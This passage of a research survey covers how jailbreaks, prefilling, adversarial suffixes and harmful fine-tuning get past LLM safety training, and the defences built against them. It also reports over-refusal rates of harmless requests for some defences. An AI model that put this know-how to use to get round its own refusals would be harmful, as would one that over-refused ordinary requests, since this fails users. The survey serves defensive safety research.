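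Zhao and colleagues used the separate harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. In tests on jailbreaks that had already worked, it correctly classified 75% of persuasive rewordings aimed at Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. But Latent Guard can't detect an attack if the model itself represents the request as harmless.

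### What different jailbreaks suppress

Some attacks do that. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three kinds of jailbreak. It found that the angle between the two directions varies by layer. In the Llama model, they are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers, where the team made its main measurements.

Attacks that give the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal high. Attacks in which another language model repeatedly reworded the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal direction active. Attacks that hide the request in a programming task suppressed both, making the activations similar to those for harmless requests. The rewording attacks are hard to explain if the refusal direction alone decides whether the model refuses, because the direction was active and the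 model still complied.

The signals often came back once the model started to write. During the replies to persona and rewording attacks, both rose to about the levels that Chua and colleagues saw in other harmful answers. The model kept going anyway, so representing its output as harmful isn't always enough to make a model stop. With the programming attacks, the signals rose only part of the way to those levels.

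*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) supports the idea that a model's activations can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the model no longer refuses. The study paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference between their activations. In three models, when role-play got the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, this difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request but only 9–14% at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26–30% of its strength at the start of the reply.

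Editing the activations at the start of the reply could restore refusal, so those activations influence whether the model refuses. But some edits also sharply raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, by 87.4 percentage points in one Gemma test. In most of the models, role-play was not the only difference between conditions, because the plain requests came with a short system prompt that the role-play versions lacked. But Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

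### Defences based on these findings

If jailbreaks work by separating harm from refusal, training could link them. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal directions are both active on harmful requests and both inactive on harmless ones. They did this for the request and the start of the reply, to catch harm that the model recognises only as it writes. The training also kept the model's predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

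Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. Attacks succeeded even less often against RepBend, an older defence, but it refused 88% of the XSTest requests on Llama and all of them on Qwen.

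The method did much less against the programming attack, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on the Llama model. That fits the measurements, since there is little harm signal for the training to connect to refusal. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples also undid the defence. The team didn't test new prompts designed to defeat it.

Coalson and Hong tried to give models a backup for refusal, which they otherwise lack. Each round of their training finds a direction that controls refusal, disables it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. After up to ten rounds, six jailbreaks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time on five models, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The difference from the best of these wasn't statistically significant, but models trained with the new method answered more harmless requests, 88.5% against 77.6%.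 Three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked against the defended models, which is a harder test than reusing old jailbreaks.

In Llama 3 8B, disabling all ten directions at once raised attack success from 0% to 1%. When the researchers trained a version with only the latest direction disabled in each round, attack success in the same test rose to 97%. This is good evidence of redundancy, but it isn't clear where all of it lies. The last five directions were hardly active on any requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had started to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. A new optimised search on the finished model found a direction whose removal gave 17% attack success, compared with 93% before the training.

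They tested no reasoning models. Redundancy also didn't always protect against prefilling attacks, which succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on three of the defended models but still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

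## Why does safety training mostly change the first few words of a reply?

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to harmful instructions started with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of the aligned Gemma-7B's replies started with "I am unable".

These openings strongly affect what follows. The researchers took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Shorter openings worked less well. After "I apologize" alone, about 14% of answers from each model were still harmful.

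A base model's training text includes many examples of someone declining a request and then explaining why, so the model can already continue a refusal. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening of a refusal likely. In the earlier example, the harmful reply had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting and a 90% chance of continuing once started. If the base model would have started it half the time, training only had to lower that chance to 1 in 1,000 and could leave the 90% unchanged. The model will look safe in ordinary tests, but someone who supplies the opening of the harmful reply gets around everything that training changed.

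To check whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers that the aligned models wouldn't normally write. At each position in an answer, they gave the base and aligned models the same text so far and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later.

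KL divergence measures every difference between two models, including style, so these curves alone can't show that the later tokens are unsafe. The attacks are better evidence that they are unsafe.

### How one weakness helps several attacks

The most direct test is prefilling, which starts the model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40, so most of the protection was lost within the first few tokens.

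Shallow training also explains why the search for an adversarial suffix can target an agreeing opening and ignore the rest of the answer. (The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw may be how one such suffix produces that opening.) Repeated sampling can produce the same opening by chance. The researchers got harmful answers to 54.9% of requests by varying the sampling settings.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples, like safety training, mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token in the training example. An aligned model's loss on harmful examples is highest at the opening, so the opening produces the largest changes to the weights. In the 100-example attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful answers had reached 22.4% after two of the six updates and 76.4%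 after four. The model's predictions changed most at the early tokens, which helps explain why so few updates were enough.

### Two ways to make refusals last longer

If shallow training causes these weaknesses, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues tested this with safety recovery examples, in which a reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. They built the training data from 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens, and otherwise the reply was an ordinary refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests, paired with the model's original answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

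| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less helpful: its win rate against an older model on a helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the model unsafe. The improvement against suffixes is good evidence that shallow training helps that attack succeed, because the recovery examples contained no suffixes. The attacks that still worked suggest it isn't the only cause.

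The other remedy protects the early tokens during fine-tuning. Let r be the probability that the model being trained gives a target token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The new loss multiplies the usual update for that token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, so w is 1 and the update is normal. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, the update shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token 100 times as likely, w is 0.0002 when β is 2, which almost stops further change. When β is 0.1, w is still 0.77.

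After training on the harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The model could still learn harmless tasks, though somewhat less well. After training on school mathematics, Llama scored 37.4% with the new loss and 41.7% with the ordinary one. The protection is useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but anyone who has the weights can defeat it by training with the ordinary loss.

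### Why training stops early

Qi and colleagues think that neither stage of training does much to change the model's behavior beyond the first few words of a reply. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't normally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it hardly ever gets a low score for continuing one.

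Bach and colleagues point instead to how training signals spread through a reply. An early token affects every later prediction, so it gets feedback from more positions than a late token does.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more precise version of this idea. It starts from autoregressive consistency, its term for a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. In the paper's idealised definition, the base model gives each token of the reply after some position t_c a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

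In supervised fine-tuning, almost all the learning happens at the words that begin a refusal, because the base model can already continue one. Training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, while a word in the middle with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01.

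Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the model's predictions after t_c is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the model's scores depend on its weights. They also show that these later predictions stay close to the base model's over a fixed number of updates. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one.

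The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Several derivatives have to stay bounded, and the learning rate has to be small, which limits how far the weights can move in total. The base model also has to be nearly certain of every later token, and real models aren't. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a "soft" version of their assumption, but at 0.5 the push on a token is still half its maximum, and the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The theorem describes a plausible cause of shallow training but doesn't show that it is strong enough to produce the measured pattern by itself.

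If models continue whatever is under way, harmful text should be able to redirect a reply at any point, even after a long refusal. To test this, the researchers inserted part of a harmful answer at a random place in a refusal and let the model continue. The attack worked more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Training on recovery examples helped less against this attack than against ordinary prefilling. With 25 harmful tokens, insertion succeeded 18.4% of the time and prefilling 3.8%. Training on the most damaging insertions cut the success rate of insertion to 2.7%, while prefilling succeeded 6.5% of the time. So a model can learn to recover near the start of a reply without learning to recover everywhere.

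Some evidence also suggests that continuing and refusing compete inside the model. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat that supported one or the other. Amplifying three of the heads that supported refusing cut one jailbreak's success rate from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three that supported continuing raised it to 64.2%. The researchers scored only the first 32 tokens of each reply, so a reply that started safely and became harmful later would have counted as safe.

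### What a prefilled opening does inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied prefilling in several small models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prefilling the reply with a few words of agreement cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered still had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe at the last token before the reply, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

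The attack could not have changed that score, because the model computes those activations before it processes the prefilled words. The probe does show that the model had a strong harm signal available and complied anyway. This fits the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found.

Kwon then added a harm direction to the activations during the reply, in a window that covered the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it throughout the first half of the window brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it everywhere. Adding it in the second half brought them back to only 6%, even at twice the strength. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal signals often return too late to stop a reply. However, refusals rose to 3% at most when Kwon changed only the tokens that the model had generated, so changing the prefilled words was essential.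 In a similar test, a random direction of the same size restored about 14% of refusals, so part of the effect has nothing to do with harm.

Prefilled words seem to influence the reply mostly through ordinary text continuation, because they also have a strong effect on the base model, which has no safety training for an attack to suppress. When Kwon blocked attention from the early reply tokens to the prefilled words, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18% in the aligned model and from 64% to 25% in the base model. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens changed almost nothing. The aligned model did shift more probability towards refusal words when attention to the prefill was blocked, so safety training also contributed to the effect, but less.

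Kwon ran the full set of tests on only two small models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack was weaker, with the model still refusing 24% of requests, and blocking attention didn't clearly restore refusal, although the base version again depended on the prefilled words. Kwon also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and the harm probe was much less sensitive to requests worded differently from its training examples. Nobody has shown that this account holds for the largest current models.

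### How deep does protection reach now?

Recovery training moves the point of failure further into the reply but doesn't remove it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with harmful prefills up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 harmful tokens, ordinary Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, while a version trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that stopped helping without saying so or that refused later.

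One defence uses the chat template. At intervals during a reply, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards them and lets the reply continue. The idea is that training has tied refusal to this marker, so inserting it can trigger a refusal even in the middle of a harmful answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

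A second version skips the extra writing and applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted marker. In open models, the probe caught nearly all harmful replies, even up to 2,500 tokens into the reply. Both versions protect a hosted model, but because they don't change the weights, an attacker running an open model can leave the check out.

Companies can also stop users from writing the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling as a way to steer Claude. A June 2026 copy of *Messages*, Anthropic's reference for developers, still had an example of a prefilled reply. But according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, whose software connects to Claude, versions 4.6 and later don't support prefilling. This blocks the direct attack on those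 models, though a user can still try to get an agreeing opening through the prompt.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to deepen the training itself by changing the order of the examples in DPO. They ranked pairs of safe and unsafe replies by whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe one, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. On Qwen3-8B, prefilling succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after this training. On Llama-3-8B, the drop was smaller, from 41.6% to 29.1%.

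The researchers also measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of the tokens in unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, standard DPO lowered it by an average of 3.3, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and the new method lowered it by an average of 9.0, which makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. Even standard DPO had some effect deep in the reply, which we would not expect from the idealised theorem. A model can still write one harmful answer after training has made another very unlikely, which may be why prefilling kept working on almost a quarter of requests.

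The main tests started from abliterated models, which have little safety behaviour left, so they show what this training can add to such models but not how deep the protection goes in commercial ones.

### Deciding before the answer begins

Models that reason before answering produce more text before they refuse or comply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that holding the written reasoning fixed made refusal much more predictable. In models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's output, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. The first few words may still matter a great deal, but they can be the first words of the reasoning rather than of the reply.

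*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a different weak point. In reasoning models with poor safety results, a probe's refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last tokens. Models with better safety results had little or no drop. The probe score doesn't prove that the drop causes the harmful answer, but the two studies together make it unlikely that refusal is determined at the same point in all reasoning models.

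Reasoning-based training can also spread safety behaviour over more of the output. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its version kept KL divergence from the base model high throughout the output on safety requests and low on general ones. High divergence alone doesn't show that a model can resist an attack.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short early passage controls the reply and try to make that passage more reliable. Before each reply, the model writes what it thinks the user wants, then whether it will comply or refuse. One version of the training rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label, so no other model has to judge the reply.

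The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Across five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The models also refused harmless requests more often, with over-refusal on XSTest rising from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Most of the safety gain comes from the written decision. A version trained to write the assessment but not the decision was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model. KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and fell afterwards.

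An attacker could still target the text after the decision. When Ma and colleagues forced the model to decide to refuse and then prefilled part of a harmful answer, the protection weakened as the prefill got longer. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills fairly well, but training gave Qwen little extra protection. The defence isn't meant to stop attackers who can write the model's side of the conversation, as anyone running an open model can.
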